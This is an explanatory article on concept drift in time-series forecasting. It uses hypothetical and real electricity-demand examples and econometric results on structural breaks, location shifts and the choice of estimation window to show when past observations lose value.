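# Concept drift in time-series forecasting: how a shift in the predicted variable reduces the value of past observations

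## What is concept drift in a forecasting problem?

Concept drift is a change over time in how one quantity depends on others. A forecasting model learns from past observations how the variable it predicts depends on information available beforehand, then applies that relationship to new cases. When the relationship changes, the same circumstances lead to a different outcome, and observations from before the change mislead the model. The term "concept drift" is used in machine learning and data mining. Econometricians study the same problem in economic series and call an abrupt change a structural break.

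The term "concept drift" dates back at least to the 1980s. Schlimmer and Granger (1986), in *Beyond incremental processing*, note that a low barometer reading sometimes means rain, but that a good sign of rain may become a poor one for months after a volcanic eruption. Their program, STAGGER, learned to sort objects by a rule about colour, size or shape, which they called the "concept". They changed the rule twice during a run. Each time, accuracy fell immediately, and the program then learned the new rule. The harder problem was telling a changed rule from a single misleading example, which is also difficult for forecasters.

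### The forecasting problem

A forecaster predicts the value of a *target*, written y, such as tomorrow's electricity demand in a region. A *predictor*, written x, is anything the forecaster knows at the time and uses to make the forecast. It may come from outside the series, like this evening's temperature, or be a past value of the target, like today's demand. The *forecast origin* is the last moment whose data the forecast may use, and the *horizon* is the number of time steps from the origin to the value being forecast. With daily data, a forecast of Thursday's demand that uses data up to Monday night has a horizon of three.

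The word "window" can refer to two different stretches of past data. The *lookback window* holds the recent values that the model takes as input each time it makes a forecast. *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (Zhao, Liu and Prakash, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the same function maps the last L values of the target and the predictors to the next H values of the target at every forecast origin. The *estimation window* is the stretch of past data used to fit that function. A model may look back two weeks for each forecast but have coefficients estimated from ten years of data. Old observations help or harm forecasts mostly through the estimation window, and a separate literature studies how far back it should reach after a change.

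To score a set of forecasts, forecasters commonly use the *mean squared forecast error* (MSFE), the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. With T for the origin, h for the horizon and ŷ for the forecast,

MSFE(h) = average over origins T of [y(T+h) − ŷ(T+h)]².

The mean squared forecast error (MSFE) squares each miss, so one miss of 4 gigawatts (GW) counts as much as sixteen misses of 1 GW. Part of the error is unavoidable. The *noise standard deviation*, σ, is the typical size of the variation in the target that the predictors don't explain, so even someone who knew exactly how demand depends on the predictors would have an MSFE of σ².

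### Two things that can change

What the model tries to learn is the *relation*, P(y|x): the distribution of the target given the predictors, or how likely each outcome is once x is known. The past data also reflect P(x), which is how often each value of the predictors comes up. Together the two make the joint distribution, the probability of seeing a particular x with a particular y:

P(x,y) = P(y|x) P(x).

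Either factor on the right can change without the other. In a hypothetical example, the next day's demand is 30 GW when the evening temperature is 18 °C, and it rises by 0.5 GW for each degree below that. Demand is then 35 GW after an evening at 8 °C and 37.5 GW after one at 3 °C. An unusually cold winter has many more evenings at 3 °C, which changes P(x) but not P(y|x). This is *input shift*, which other authors call covariate shift or virtual drift. Demand is higher than in past winters, but the model predicts the increase from the temperature.

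Suppose instead that winter temperatures are normal, but many homes have replaced gas boilers with electric heat pumps, so each degree of cold now adds 0.8 GW. Demand on an 8 °C evening is now 38 GW, and the old model's forecast is 3 GW too low. At 3 °C it is 4.5 GW too low. The change would not be visible in temperature records. This is *concept drift*, meaning that P(y|x) changes over time for at least some x. In this example, summer demand is unchanged. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, call this kind of partial change subconcept drift. Past observations remain as useful as before where P(y|x) has not changed.

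Input shift can also cause forecast errors. If the estimation window contains only mild winters, the forecaster has little evidence about demand at −10 °C, and a straight line that fits well at 8 °C may be badly wrong there. The forecaster then needs more data on severe cold. Such data may be scarce, but even observations from a hard winter thirty years ago remain valid if the relation between temperature and demand has not changed since.

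### Which changes deserve the name

Researchers agree on the factorisation but disagree about which changes in it count as concept drift. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013), the source of the standard vocabulary, defines concept drift broadly as any change in the joint distribution between two times. It separates "real" drift, a change in P(y|x) with or without a change in P(x), from "virtual" drift, a change in P(x) alone. In its example of real drift, someone who has been reading property news to find a flat buys a home and starts planning a holiday. Articles on holiday homes become relevant and articles on ordinary housing stop being relevant, although the stream of articles is the same as before. The drift is virtual if the portal gets a new editor and the writing style changes, because the articles look different but the same ones are relevant.

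Webb and colleagues also adopt the joint definition, as do Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) in *Learning under Concept Drift*. Lu and colleagues do so partly for practical reasons, noting that changes in the relation usually come with changes in the predictors and that a growing number of publications already used the term in the broad sense. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) still uses the term this way.

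Other authors use a much stricter definition. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, prefer the name "concept shift". For problems in which the predictors cause the outcome, they require that P(y|x) change while P(x) stays the same. They set aside the case in which both change because it is rarer and they considered it impossible to solve. Zhao and colleagues apply the same condition to forecasting, as does *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026). A third group counts any change in P(y|x), whether or not P(x) also changes. *Frouros* (2022), which describes a software library for detecting drift, states this explicitly, and the survey by Wu, Teng and colleagues (2025), *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series*, also puts no condition on P(x).

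These groups do not use the terms consistently. Zhao and colleagues cite the review by Lu and colleagues for the strict definition, although that review chose the broad one. They also describe their definition as consistent with the "real" drift of Gama and colleagues, who allow P(x) to change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues even found a paper that used "covariate shift" for a change in P(y|x), which the term normally excludes. *Enhancing Forecasting Accuracy in Dynamic Environments via PELT-Driven Drift Detection* (2025) defines concept drift by the relation between inputs and target, but places its drift points where P(x) changes, without looking at the target. This method would miss a change in how homes respond to the same weather. It therefore helps to check the formulas before comparing two papers on concept drift.

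From here on, concept drift means only a change in P(y|x), the relation between the inputs and the predicted variable, because the value of past observations depends on that relation. The broad definition covers both cases in which the old observations are still right and cases in which they are wrong, and a forecaster should treat the two in nearly opposite ways. Gama and colleagues partly concede this. They define the term broadly but devote their survey mainly to real drift, because only changes that affect the prediction call for adaptation.

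The further requirement that P(x) stay fixed is hard to meet in forecasting, where past values of the target are often among the predictors. Suppose each value in a series is 2 plus 0.8 times the previous value, plus noise. The series has an average of 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10. If the 2 becomes a 3, the relation between predictor and target changes immediately, and the expected values climb from 10 to 11, then 11.8, then 12.44, toward a new average of 15. Because each value is the predictor for the next, the drift itself makes P(x) start to change one step later. By the strictest definition, only the first step would be concept drift. Webb and colleagues object to the requirement more generally, because one often wants to say that the relation and P(x) have both changed. They call a change in the relation with P(x) fixed "pure class drift". The pure case is still the best one to study first, since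 only the changed relation can explain a loss of accuracy.

### What is not drift

An outlier is a single anomalous observation, such as demand on the day of a power cut. The relation is the same before and after, and Gama and colleagues say explicitly that the model should not adapt to outliers. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) reports a proposal that the definition of drift exclude them by requiring the new distribution to last for at least two time points. Webb and colleagues also want a minimum duration before they call a relation stable, but they leave its length open because it will differ from field to field. They describe an intermediate case, the "blip", which is a short run of observations that all follow a different relation. Their example is an online shop's sales on Cyber Monday, a day of heavy discounts just after Thanksgiving in the United States. Researchers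 have not settled whether blips count as drift.

The date of Cyber Monday is known in advance. If the calendar is among the predictors, high sales on that day follow from that value of x and are not drift. In *Black-Mamba*, Soriano, Tonellotto and Gotta (2026) call variation that a model can reconstruct from its inputs explained variation, and they define drift in forecasting as the change that remains after conditioning on those inputs. Daily and weekly cycles therefore no longer count as drift once the hour and the day of the week are predictors. Webb and colleagues, however, give the four seasons of a city's weather as an example of cyclical drift. I think the difference is in how they define drift, not in how they describe the weather.

 

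The two papers assume different model inputs. A definition in *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) is consistent with this, because it counts only unforeseeable changes as concept drift, and a forecaster can include a foreseeable cycle among the predictors.

Similarly, if demand grows by 1 GW a year, the relation is stable for a model that has the year as a predictor, and drift begins only when the growth rate changes. The predictors encode a trend or a season only if a model could learn its form from the estimation window, as a slope that had held for years or a cycle that had repeated several times. Without this condition, no change would ever count as drift, because every date could have its own distribution of outcomes, which no model could learn from past data.

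Drift therefore depends on what the model has to work with, and the heat pumps show how far this goes. Pick a home at random and let z stand for its type of heating. Then

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x,z) P(z|x), summed over the types of heating z.

Homes with heat pumps and homes with gas may each respond to cold as they always did, while only the mix of the two, P(z|x), changes. In a model with temperature as its sole predictor, the relation between temperature and the forecast variable then drifts. Lu and colleagues likewise name hidden variables, which nobody can measure directly, as a possible cause of drift. If the forecaster adds the share of homes with heat pumps to the predictors, the same change becomes an input shift. The forecast is still not easy if the share was 5% throughout the estimation window and is now 30%, because the model was estimated without any observations near the current value.

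Because concept drift depends on the inputs, it can also occur when only the measuring equipment has changed. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration* lists sensor replacement and recalibration as typical sources of covariate shift, whereas Gama and colleagues use a replacement sensor with a different calibration to illustrate abrupt concept drift. For a sensor that supplies a predictor, Gama and colleagues' classification is more accurate. Suppose a new thermometer reads 2 °C too high. A reading of 10 °C now means a true temperature of 8 °C and a demand of 35 GW, whereas the old relation gives 34 GW. Both the distribution of readings and the demand expected at each reading have changed.

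After conditioning on good predictors, less drift may remain than the literature suggests. Soriano and colleagues ran drift diagnostics on eight public forecasting benchmarks and found material concept drift in only two, exchange rates and road traffic. Other diagnostics or inputs could give a different count.

### Abrupt, gradual and recurring drift

In *abrupt drift*, a new relation replaces the old one at a single point in time, as with the new thermometer. In *gradual drift*, the relation changes over time, either in small steps (*incremental* drift, as when a sensor slowly wears out) or because the new relation appears more and more often until the old one is gone. In *recurring drift*, an earlier relation returns; Gama and colleagues give fashion as an example.

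Webb and colleagues write the second form of gradual drift as a mixture. At time t the distribution is (1 − f) times the old one plus f times the new one, where f rises from 0 to 1 during the transition. They call this "probabilistic" drift, while Gama and colleagues use "gradual" only for this form. Whether a drift is abrupt or gradual also depends partly on the time scale. Webb and colleagues call a drift abrupt if the transition takes no longer than some maximum, which they leave each field to set. If households take a fortnight to adjust to a new electricity tariff, the change is abrupt in yearly data and gradual in hourly data.

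Econometricians describe the same events through the parameters of a model. In the model y = α + βx + noise, where the noise has standard deviation σ, a *structural break* is a date at which the true α, β or σ changes abruptly, so it is a form of abrupt drift. A break only in the process that generates x is an input shift. Econometricians usually describe gradual drift as time-varying parameters and recurring drift as regime switching. *A survey on machine learning for recurring concept drifting data streams* (Suárez-Cetrulo, Quintana and Cervantes, 2023) lists the lack of links between concept-drift research and the traditional time-series literature as an open issue.

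A *location shift* is a change in the average level of the target that the predictors do not explain. In the equation above, it is a change in α. If a new data centre draws a constant 2 GW whatever the weather, a model that uses only temperature will forecast 2 GW too low on average until it is changed. Zhao and colleagues would probably call this "temporal shift", their term for a change in the distribution of the series itself. Neural forecasting models commonly handle such shifts by normalisation, which rescales the data before they enter the model. Under the definition based on P(y|x), the same change is concept drift when temperature is the only predictor.

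## Why do past observations lose value when the target shifts and the predictors do not?

In a hypothetical town, air conditioning drives the demand for electricity. For 90 days, average demand in megawatts (MW) is 100 + 2 × temperature in °C. On day 91 a data centre opens and draws a steady 10 MW, so for the last 10 days the relation is 110 + 2 × temperature. A forecaster fits a straight line to all 100 days by least squares. The slope is 2 in both periods and the distribution of temperatures is the same, so the fitted slope is also 2. The fitted intercept is the average of the two true intercepts weighted by days, 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 110 = 101. The true intercept for the next day is 110, so the forecast is 9 MW too low at any temperature.

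The 90 old observations are accurate, but they predate the data centre, and the forecaster needs to predict demand with it running. Least squares gives each day the same weight, so the line sits 1 MW too high on the 90 old days and 9 MW too low on the 10 new ones, and these errors cancel. The misplaced intercept adds 0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 9² = 9 to the average squared error over the 100 days, but 81 to the expected squared error of the next forecast. If the noise standard deviation σ is 3 MW, estimating the MSFE from the fit gives 18, but the true figure is 90.

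New data reduce this error slowly. If the forecaster keeps all the old days and refits after n new ones, the error is 900/(90 + n) MW. It is still 5 MW after 90 new days and takes 810 days to reach 1 MW. Dropping old days reduces the error faster but leaves fewer days for estimating the line.

Suppose instead that the slope changes from 2 to 3 on day 91, because many homes have just installed air conditioning. The line fitted to all 100 days is then 100 + 2.1 × temperature, and the forecast is too low by 0.9 MW per degree, or 4.5 MW at 5 °C and 27 MW at 30 °C. A forecaster who checked the model in a cool week would find little wrong with it. The old observations also lose value unevenly, since those from cool days still give nearly the right demand and those from hot days are far off.

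Neither change is visible in the temperature record. The forecasts also look normal, because the model computes them from temperature alone and predicts the same demand for a 20 °C day before and after the shift. Forecasters can detect the shift only from actual demand, which they observe after making the forecast. A forecaster who works a week ahead has already issued forecasts for the next six days when the first surprising figure comes in. The wait is longer in economics, because statistical offices publish figures late and then revise them.

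Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, give the general condition for the target to shift while the predictors do not. They describe the data as a causal graph, in which each variable arises from its direct causes through some mechanism. If the mechanism that produces the target changes, P(y|x) changes. If the target also does not influence any predictor, P(x) stays the same. Electricity demand does not affect the weather, so the town meets the condition.

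### The variable that nobody recorded

Demand in the town rose on day 91 because a data centre opened. Let z be 1 on days with the data centre and 0 on days without it. Then 100 + 2 × temperature + 10z describes all 100 days with constant coefficients. The fitted intercept of 101 is 100 + 10 × 0.1, where 0.1 is the share of days with z = 1. The fitted line therefore matches the sample average but is wrong on each individual day.

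This is the sum over a hidden variable from the previous section, with the data centre in place of the heat pumps. *Calibration of Time-Series Forecasting* (2023) weights that sum by P(z) instead of P(z|x), which is correct only if the hidden variable z is independent of the predictors x. The paper's example breaks that condition, because people buy both hot cocoa and coats in winter, so a cocoa purchase is evidence that it is winter. In the town, P(z) and P(z|x) are equal because temperatures were the same with and without the data centre.

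Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, designed learning programs for problems in which the right answer depends on something the program has no record of. One of their examples is a system that moved work between computers in a cluster when one became overloaded. What counts as overloaded depends on the mix of disk, processor and memory use, but the system's only inputs were queue lengths. The same queue lengths could indicate overload under one mix of work and normal running under another. Widmer and Kubat point out that such contexts can also return.

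In a trivial sense, every drift has a hidden variable behind it, but naming that variable improves forecasts only if the forecaster can measure it, has seen it vary, and knows its value for the day in question. *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (Clements and Hendry, 2010) takes a model whose coefficients change at a known date and adds terms that switch on at that date. The extended model has constant coefficients, so the paper concludes that a structural break is as much a feature of the model as of the data. But the added terms don't improve forecasts made before the switch. Until day 91, z was always 0, so no amount of earlier data could have revealed that its coefficient is 10.

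The forecaster also can't always tell what kind of change has happened. Barboza and colleagues give the example of a treatment that doctors offer mostly to the severely ill. If patients become sicker, the recorded link between treatment and recovery changes, although the treatment works as well as before. A forecaster with only observational data and no record of severity can't distinguish this from a change in the treatment's effect. Someone who only wants to predict recovery needs to update the model either way. The distinction matters more for judging whether the old relation is likely to return.

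Rooftop solar power in New England is an example. The region had less than 80 MW of solar capacity in 2010 and about 7,300 MW by the end of 2023, according to ISO New England's *Solar Power Impact*. Most of it sits on roofs and car parks, where the grid operator can't monitor output in real time, so the operator sees it as lower demand. On a cool, sunny day in April 2018, New Englanders drew less power from the grid at midday than overnight for the first time. Spring sunshine had not changed, but its effect on grid demand had. A model estimated on data from before 2010 would have missed this effect almost entirely.

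The operator responded in 2019 by beginning to include estimates of small-scale solar output, the hidden variable, as a predictor in its daily demand models. ISO New England's *Earth Day 2020* (2020) described an accurate forecast of cloud cover as critical to the demand forecast. Including the solar estimates removes much of the drift but adds a new source of error, because the operator now also has to forecast the clouds.

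Data centres are a harder case. The EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, found that annual commercial electricity sales in Virginia rose by nearly 30 million megawatt-hours between 2019 and 2025, an average increase of about 3.4 GW in demand. The agency attributes the growth largely to data centres, but also to electric vehicles and the electrification of buildings, which may not respond to the weather in the same way.

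Even for data centres alone, researchers make different assumptions about how demand changes. *Grid Capacity Expansion under Data Centers and Electrified Manufacturing Large Loads* (2026) assumes that data centres consume constant power all year, which changes only the intercept. In *Reliability-based Sizing of Energy Storage for Large Load Integration* (2026), cooling power rises linearly with outdoor temperature, so the slope changes too. The second assumption seems closer to the physics, and it implies that a forecaster who corrects only the average level will still underestimate demand on hot days.

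The change also varies by region. Koomey (2026), in *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association*, compared four large utility areas in Ohio and found significant growth in recent years in only one, AEP Ohio. Old observations from the other three are presumably still useful. A single model for all four would tend to forecast too low in AEP Ohio and too high elsewhere. But the growth may be spreading. Skinner (2026), in *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*, reports that the body that monitors North American grid reliability expects demand to rise this winter in 21 of the 23 regions it assesses, partly because of data centres.

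To add data-centre capacity to their predictors, as New England did with solar, forecasters would need to know how much will be running on the day. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) argues that this depends on hardware, competition between AI companies, supply chains and policy, which are outside traditional demand models. Developers may also apply to connect the same project in several places, which inflates the total capacity requested.

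Adding a measured proxy for what changed may remove only part of the forecast error after a shift. *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues, 2023) fitted a model of French demand to temperature and calendar data from 2014 to 2017. From October 2022 to the end of February 2023, during an energy crisis in which the government asked people to save power, demand averaged 10.6% below the level the model implied. The paper then added an index of how many people were at work, built from mobile-phone network data. This reduced the typical error (the square root of the MSFE) of its best forecast from 1.4 to 1.16 GW, but reduced that of a plain model like the one used to measure the drop only from 2.3 to 2.17 GW. Presence at work was apparently part of what had changed, but most of the error remained. High prices and deliberate saving, which the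 index does not measure directly, are likely candidates for the rest.

### When the predictors are past values of the target

Many forecasting models have no outside variables at all and predict a series from its own past. As the previous section showed, a shift then enters the predictors after one step. The example there was

y(t) = c + 0.8 y(t−1) + noise,

in which c moves from 2 to 3 and the mean from 10 to 15.

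The feedback helps the forecaster, since recent values bring news of the shift into the forecast even if nobody touches the coefficients. It doesn't help enough. Suppose the forecaster keeps the old model, with c = 2, and forecasts h steps ahead from the latest value y(T). On average the series will in fact be at

15 + 0.8^h (y(T) − 15),

because each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance to the new mean. The old model's forecast is

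10 + 0.8^h (y(T) − 10).

Subtracting the second from the first gives the bias, the average amount by which the forecast is too low:

5 (1 − 0.8^h).

The latest value y(T) cancels out, so the bias is the same one step after the shift as a hundred steps after it, as long as the forecaster keeps the old coefficients. The table shows forecasts made after the series has settled at its new mean of 15.

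| Horizon h | Old model's forecast | Average outcome | Bias in the level | Bias in the change since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 15 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 13.2 | 15 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 15 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 15 | 4.5 | 0.1 |

The model's one-step forecast is off by only a fifth of the shift because it starts from a recent value. Five steps ahead, the model has lost most of that advantage. In the town with the data centre, by contrast, the forecast horizon made no difference because temperature gave no information about the shift.

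### The pull back to the old mean

The pattern in the table has a name, equilibrium correction. Subtract y(t−1) from both sides of the old model and it becomes

y(t) − y(t−1) = −0.2 × (y(t−1) − 10) + noise.

Whenever the series is above 10, the model forecasts a fall that closes a fifth of the gap. This was right while the true mean was 10. Once the mean is 15, the series stays near 15, but the model keeps forecasting a fall towards 10.

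Econometricians used to call models of this form "error-correction models". Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, argue that the name is misleading because, when the equilibrium moves, the models still return to the old one and so do not correct their errors. This large class includes ordinary regressions, systems in which several series depend on one another's past, and many of the models that central banks and financial firms use.

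The best-known illustration is in Castle and Hendry's *Seeing into the Future*, which plots inflation-adjusted US GDP alongside many successive forecasts, each reaching eight quarters ahead. Around the 2008 recession, GDP turned down while the forecasts kept rising. Castle and Hendry call the plot a hedgehog graph because each forecast sticks out from the line of actual GDP like a spine. The errors were very large at the start of the recession, and the forecasts did not become accurate until near the bottom. In general, the largest and most persistent errors came after growth had slowed or turned negative. Castle and Hendry attribute them to equilibrium correction, which pulls forecasts back toward the old growth path until someone revises the model or the old path returns.

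The graph is somewhat weaker evidence of a changed relation than it looks. Every forecast issued in the two years before the fall spans at least part of it, so many of the spines miss the same fall. The forecasts made during the recession are stronger evidence because they started from a lower level and still pointed up. Even these are not conclusive, since several poor quarters in a row, each unforeseeable, could produce similar spines with the relation unchanged.

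Clements and Hendry describe a case whose cause is better documented. In 1984 a change in UK law introduced interest on current accounts for ordinary customers. These accounts are part of M1, the stock of money that people can spend at once, so people gave up much less interest by holding M1. A model of M1 had been stable for almost a decade. When fitted to data up to mid-1985, it forecast falls in M1 one quarter ahead during the fastest rise on record. Almost all the outcomes over the next four years lay outside its 95% intervals. The hidden variable was the interest rate on M1 itself, which had been zero until 1984 and was missing from the model.

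In the M1 case, forecasts many quarters ahead were mostly more accurate than forecasts of the next quarter. This differs from the table's main column because Clements and Hendry were forecasting the growth of M1, while that column concerns a level. The last column gives the error in the forecast change from one step to the next, which shrinks with the horizon because the model forecasts a return to the old mean that is quick at first and then slows. The errors in growth still add up, so the forecast level ends up wrong by nearly the full shift. Castle and Hendry therefore advise forecasters to add up their growth forecasts and check the resulting levels.

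### Do location shifts cause most forecast failures?

Clements and Hendry developed these cases into a general account of why economic forecasts go wrong. They define *forecast failure* as forecasts that are significantly worse than the model's fit to past data, or its earlier record, would suggest. A volatile series may therefore be hard to forecast without any forecast failure. They argue that location shifts are the main cause of such failure, and that a badly specified model alone does not cause it.

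Suppose demand in the town equals its overall average, plus an effect of how far temperature is from its own average, plus a similar effect of humidity. If the forecaster leaves out humidity, the errors are larger, but the forecasts aren't pushed up or down, because the humidity term averages zero over many days. The errors were just as large in the past data, so the forecaster already knows how inaccurate the model is. But if the overall average shifts, every later forecast is off by the size of the shift until the forecaster updates the estimate, even if the model described the past perfectly.

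Changes in slope fall in between. Suppose the temperature in the town averages 20 °C, so average demand is 140 MW. On day 91 the relation changes from 100 + 2 × temperature to 80 + 3 × temperature, which also gives 140 MW at 20 °C. The line fitted to all 100 days is now 98 + 2.1 × temperature. It is 13.5 MW too high at 5 °C and 9 MW too low at 30 °C, but the errors average zero over the whole range of weather, so the model has become less accurate but not biased.

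Clements and Hendry simulated two series, each of which depends on the previous values of both. They changed every intercept and feedback coefficient by 30 to 100 times the noise standard deviation but kept the long-run means the same. A plot of the result looked almost the same as one with no change. When they moved only the long-run means, by three standard deviations, the change was obvious. The plots show the data rather than forecast errors, so they are direct evidence that a large change in the coefficients is easy to overlook, but only indirect evidence of how much it would worsen forecasts.

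Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, extend the argument to predictors whose averages change, and say that the forecasts remain unbiased if the target's average is constant. This holds only if the forecaster also updates the predictors' averages. If the town's average temperature rises from 20 to 25 °C and average demand stays at 140 MW, a model that still measures temperature from 20 °C will forecast 150 MW on average.

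A rival explanation is that very large shocks hit economies more often than a normal distribution predicts. Clements and Hendry reply that a large shock can be followed by another of either sign. After a location shift, forecast errors keep the same sign period after period, as they did for M1. This seems a sound way to tell the two apart, but only when there are enough forecasts after the event to show a run of errors with the same sign.

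The account has limits outside economics. It focuses mainly on bias, but MSFE counts any large error, whether or not it comes from bias. In the example with the tilted slope, the change adds 0.81 times the variance of temperature to the average squared error. If temperatures have a standard deviation of 10 °C, that is 81, the same amount the data centre added. The errors also average zero only over the full range of weather. In July the forecasts would be too low day after day, which the operator would reasonably call a systematic error.

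Location shifts and mis-specification can be linked causes of forecast failure. The M1 model failed because of a location shift, which occurred because the model left out an interest rate. Castle and colleagues accept that some mis-specification is necessary for failure, since a model that matched the process before and after the change would not fail. Their argument rules out mis-specification as a cause only when the process does not change. Mis-specification is still the fault worth fixing for a forecaster who could have measured the missing variable.

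Forecasts can also fail when the relation between the predictors and the target has not changed. If a model has the wrong functional form, a shift in the predictors can expose the mistake and produce errors that look like those from a location shift. Clements and Hendry allow that changes in the correlations between predictors can have a similar effect, although they regard this as a lesser cause of failure.

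Their evidence comes mostly from national economic data, where series are short and forecasts depend heavily on past values. Hourly electricity demand has far more observations and strong outside predictors, and slope changes may well matter more there. The French winter still fits their account because the researchers measured the drop as a change in average demand after allowing for temperature and season.

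The theory offers no way to predict the shift. A forecast made before the shift for a date after it will be wrong, and no test on earlier data could have detected the M1 failure in advance, because nothing in the data had yet changed. A forecaster can influence how long the errors last afterwards by refitting the model or making quick adjustments such as intercept correction, which adds the latest error to the next forecast.

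## After an abrupt shift, how much of the old data is worth keeping?

Ten days after the data centre opens in the hypothetical town, the forecaster has 90 days of data from before the opening and 10 from after. A model fitted to all 100 days produces forecasts that are 9 MW too low. Dropping the old days removes that error but leaves only 10 days of data for estimating the new level of demand.

Suppose the forecaster knows that each degree still adds 2 MW and subtracts the temperature effect from every day's demand. The remaining demand has a level of 100 MW before the opening and 110 MW after it, plus noise with a standard deviation σ of 3 MW. The average of the ten new days typically misses the true level by 3/√10, or 0.95 MW, which is far less than 9 MW.

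But if the data centre had drawn only 1 MW, the average of all 100 days would have been 0.9 MW too low, with a typical random error of 0.3 MW on top. Its average squared error would have been 0.9² + 0.3² = 0.9, the same as for the ten new days alone. After any smaller shift, throwing away the old days would make the forecasts worse.

### Bias against noise

In the simplest general case, the mean of the target moves by Δ at a known date. The forecaster averages the last v1 observations from before the shift and all v2 observations from after it, and uses the average as the forecast. The next outcome has its own unavoidable noise, with variance σ². The average has estimation noise, with variance σ²/(v1 + v2). It is also biased, because a share v1/(v1 + v2) of the observations come from the old mean, so the average is off by that share of Δ. If the noise is independent from one observation to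 the next, these parts add up:

MSFE = σ² + σ²/(v1 + v2) + (v1/(v1 + v2))² Δ².

More old data reduce the estimation noise and increase the bias. With no old data, the last two terms come to σ²/v2. With one old observation they come to σ²/(v2 + 1) + Δ²/(v2 + 1)², which is smaller only if

Δ² < σ² (1 + 1/v2).

With ten new observations, adding one old observation therefore helps only if the shift is smaller than about 1.05σ, which is 3.15 MW for the town. The shift there was 10 MW, so adding one would not help.

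To find the best number of old observations, write a for their share, v1/(v1 + v2). The total number of observations is then v2/(1 − a), and the part of the MSFE that depends on a is

σ²(1 − a)/v2 + a²Δ².

Raising a lowers the first term at a constant rate of σ²/v2 and raises the second at a rate of 2aΔ². The two rates are equal when

a = σ²/(2 v2 Δ²).

If this comes to 1 or more, the forecaster should keep all the old data. The table applies the formula to ten new observations and up to 90 old ones. "Extra error" is the MSFE minus the unavoidable σ², in units of σ².

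| Shift Δ | Best share of old data | Old observations to keep | Extra error, new data only | Extra error, best window | Extra error, all 90 old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | all | 90 | 0.100 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 0.25σ | 0.80 | 40 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.061 |
| 0.5σ | 0.20 | 2 or 3 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.213 |
| 1σ | 0.05 | 1 at most | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.820 |
| 2σ | 0.01 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 3.250 |

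With ten new observations, the best number of old observations to keep falls from 90 to 2 or 3 as the shift grows from a tenth to half of the noise standard deviation, σ. Wrongly dropping the old data adds at most 0.1σ² to the mean squared error, while wrongly keeping it can add many times that. A forecaster who knows the date of a shift but not its size should therefore lean towards dropping the old data once there are about ten new observations. With only two, dropping it can add up to 0.5σ², and the case for keeping some is much stronger.

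Old data also lose value as new data arrive. After a shift of 0.25σ, the best number of old observations to keep is 40 when there are ten new ones and about 10 when there are 50, and it never falls below 8. Old data stay useful after larger shifts if the noise is correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 from one day to the next, the average of ten new days is only about as reliable as the average of four independent ones.

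### Regression with outside predictors

Most forecasters estimate a relation with predictors, not just a mean. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, derived the best share of old data for a linear regression. They assumed that the predictors are unrelated to the noise at every date, which is reasonable for the weather. If the predictors have the same distribution before and after the shift, the best share is

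a = (1 − ψ) / (2 (v2 R − ψ)).

Here ψ is the old noise variance minus the new one, divided by the new one, so it is negative if the data have become noisier. R is the squared shift at the predictor values of the day in question, divided by the new noise variance and by a factor that grows with the number of coefficients. If the noise is unchanged and there are no predictors, R is Δ²/σ² and the formula reduces to the one for a mean.

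The best share of old data to keep is larger when the shift is small, when the noise has increased, and when there are few new observations. After a shift of 0.5σ with ten new observations, the forecaster should keep two or three old ones if the noise has not changed. The number rises to four if the old noise had half the standard deviation of the new, because the old observations are more precise, and falls to one if the old noise variance was 1.5 times the new. The best share also grows with the number of coefficients, because each must be estimated from the same short sample. For the same shift in the forecast, it is typically about ten times as large for a model with ten coefficients as for a model with one.

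R depends on the predictors, so the best window depends on the day. In the previous section's example of a tilted relation, demand changed from 100 + 2 × temperature to 80 + 3 × temperature, and the two lines cross at 20 °C. With ten new days, σ = 3 MW, and temperatures that average 20 °C with a standard deviation of 10 °C, the best window by the formula includes all 90 old days for a forecast at 20 °C, about eight for one at 21 °C, and none for one at 30 °C. Few forecasters would know both lines well enough to change the window every morning, but the example shows why it's hard to choose one window for a whole model.

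Pesaran and Timmermann also give a result for a forecaster who wants a single window for all days. For one predictor with mean zero and variance ω², a slope that changes from β1 to β2, and v = v1 + v2,

MSFE = σ² + ω²(β1 − β2)² v1(v1 + 2)/(v(v + 2)) + σ²/(v − 2).

This has the same form as the formula for a mean, but the estimation noise is larger because a slope is harder to estimate than an average. If the slope change typically moves the outcome by 0.5σ and there are ten new observations, the best number of old ones to keep is three or four.

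### When the predictors are past values of the target

These results don't carry over to models that predict a series from its own past, because past values of the target contain past noise. Pesaran and Timmermann (2003), in *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*, simulated models in which each value depends on the previous one. Least squares estimates of that dependence are too low on average in short samples. When the true coefficient is 0.9, the average estimate is 0.53 with ten observations and 0.86 with 100.

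An estimate from new data alone is therefore biased too, and old data can offset the bias. If the coefficient falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the average estimate from ten new observations is 0.37. Adding five old observations, which follow the stronger dependence, raises it to 0.56. The first few old observations thus reduce both bias and noise, but as the forecaster adds more, further reductions in noise come with more bias. Ten old observations raise the average estimate to 0.64, and 100 raise it to 0.85.

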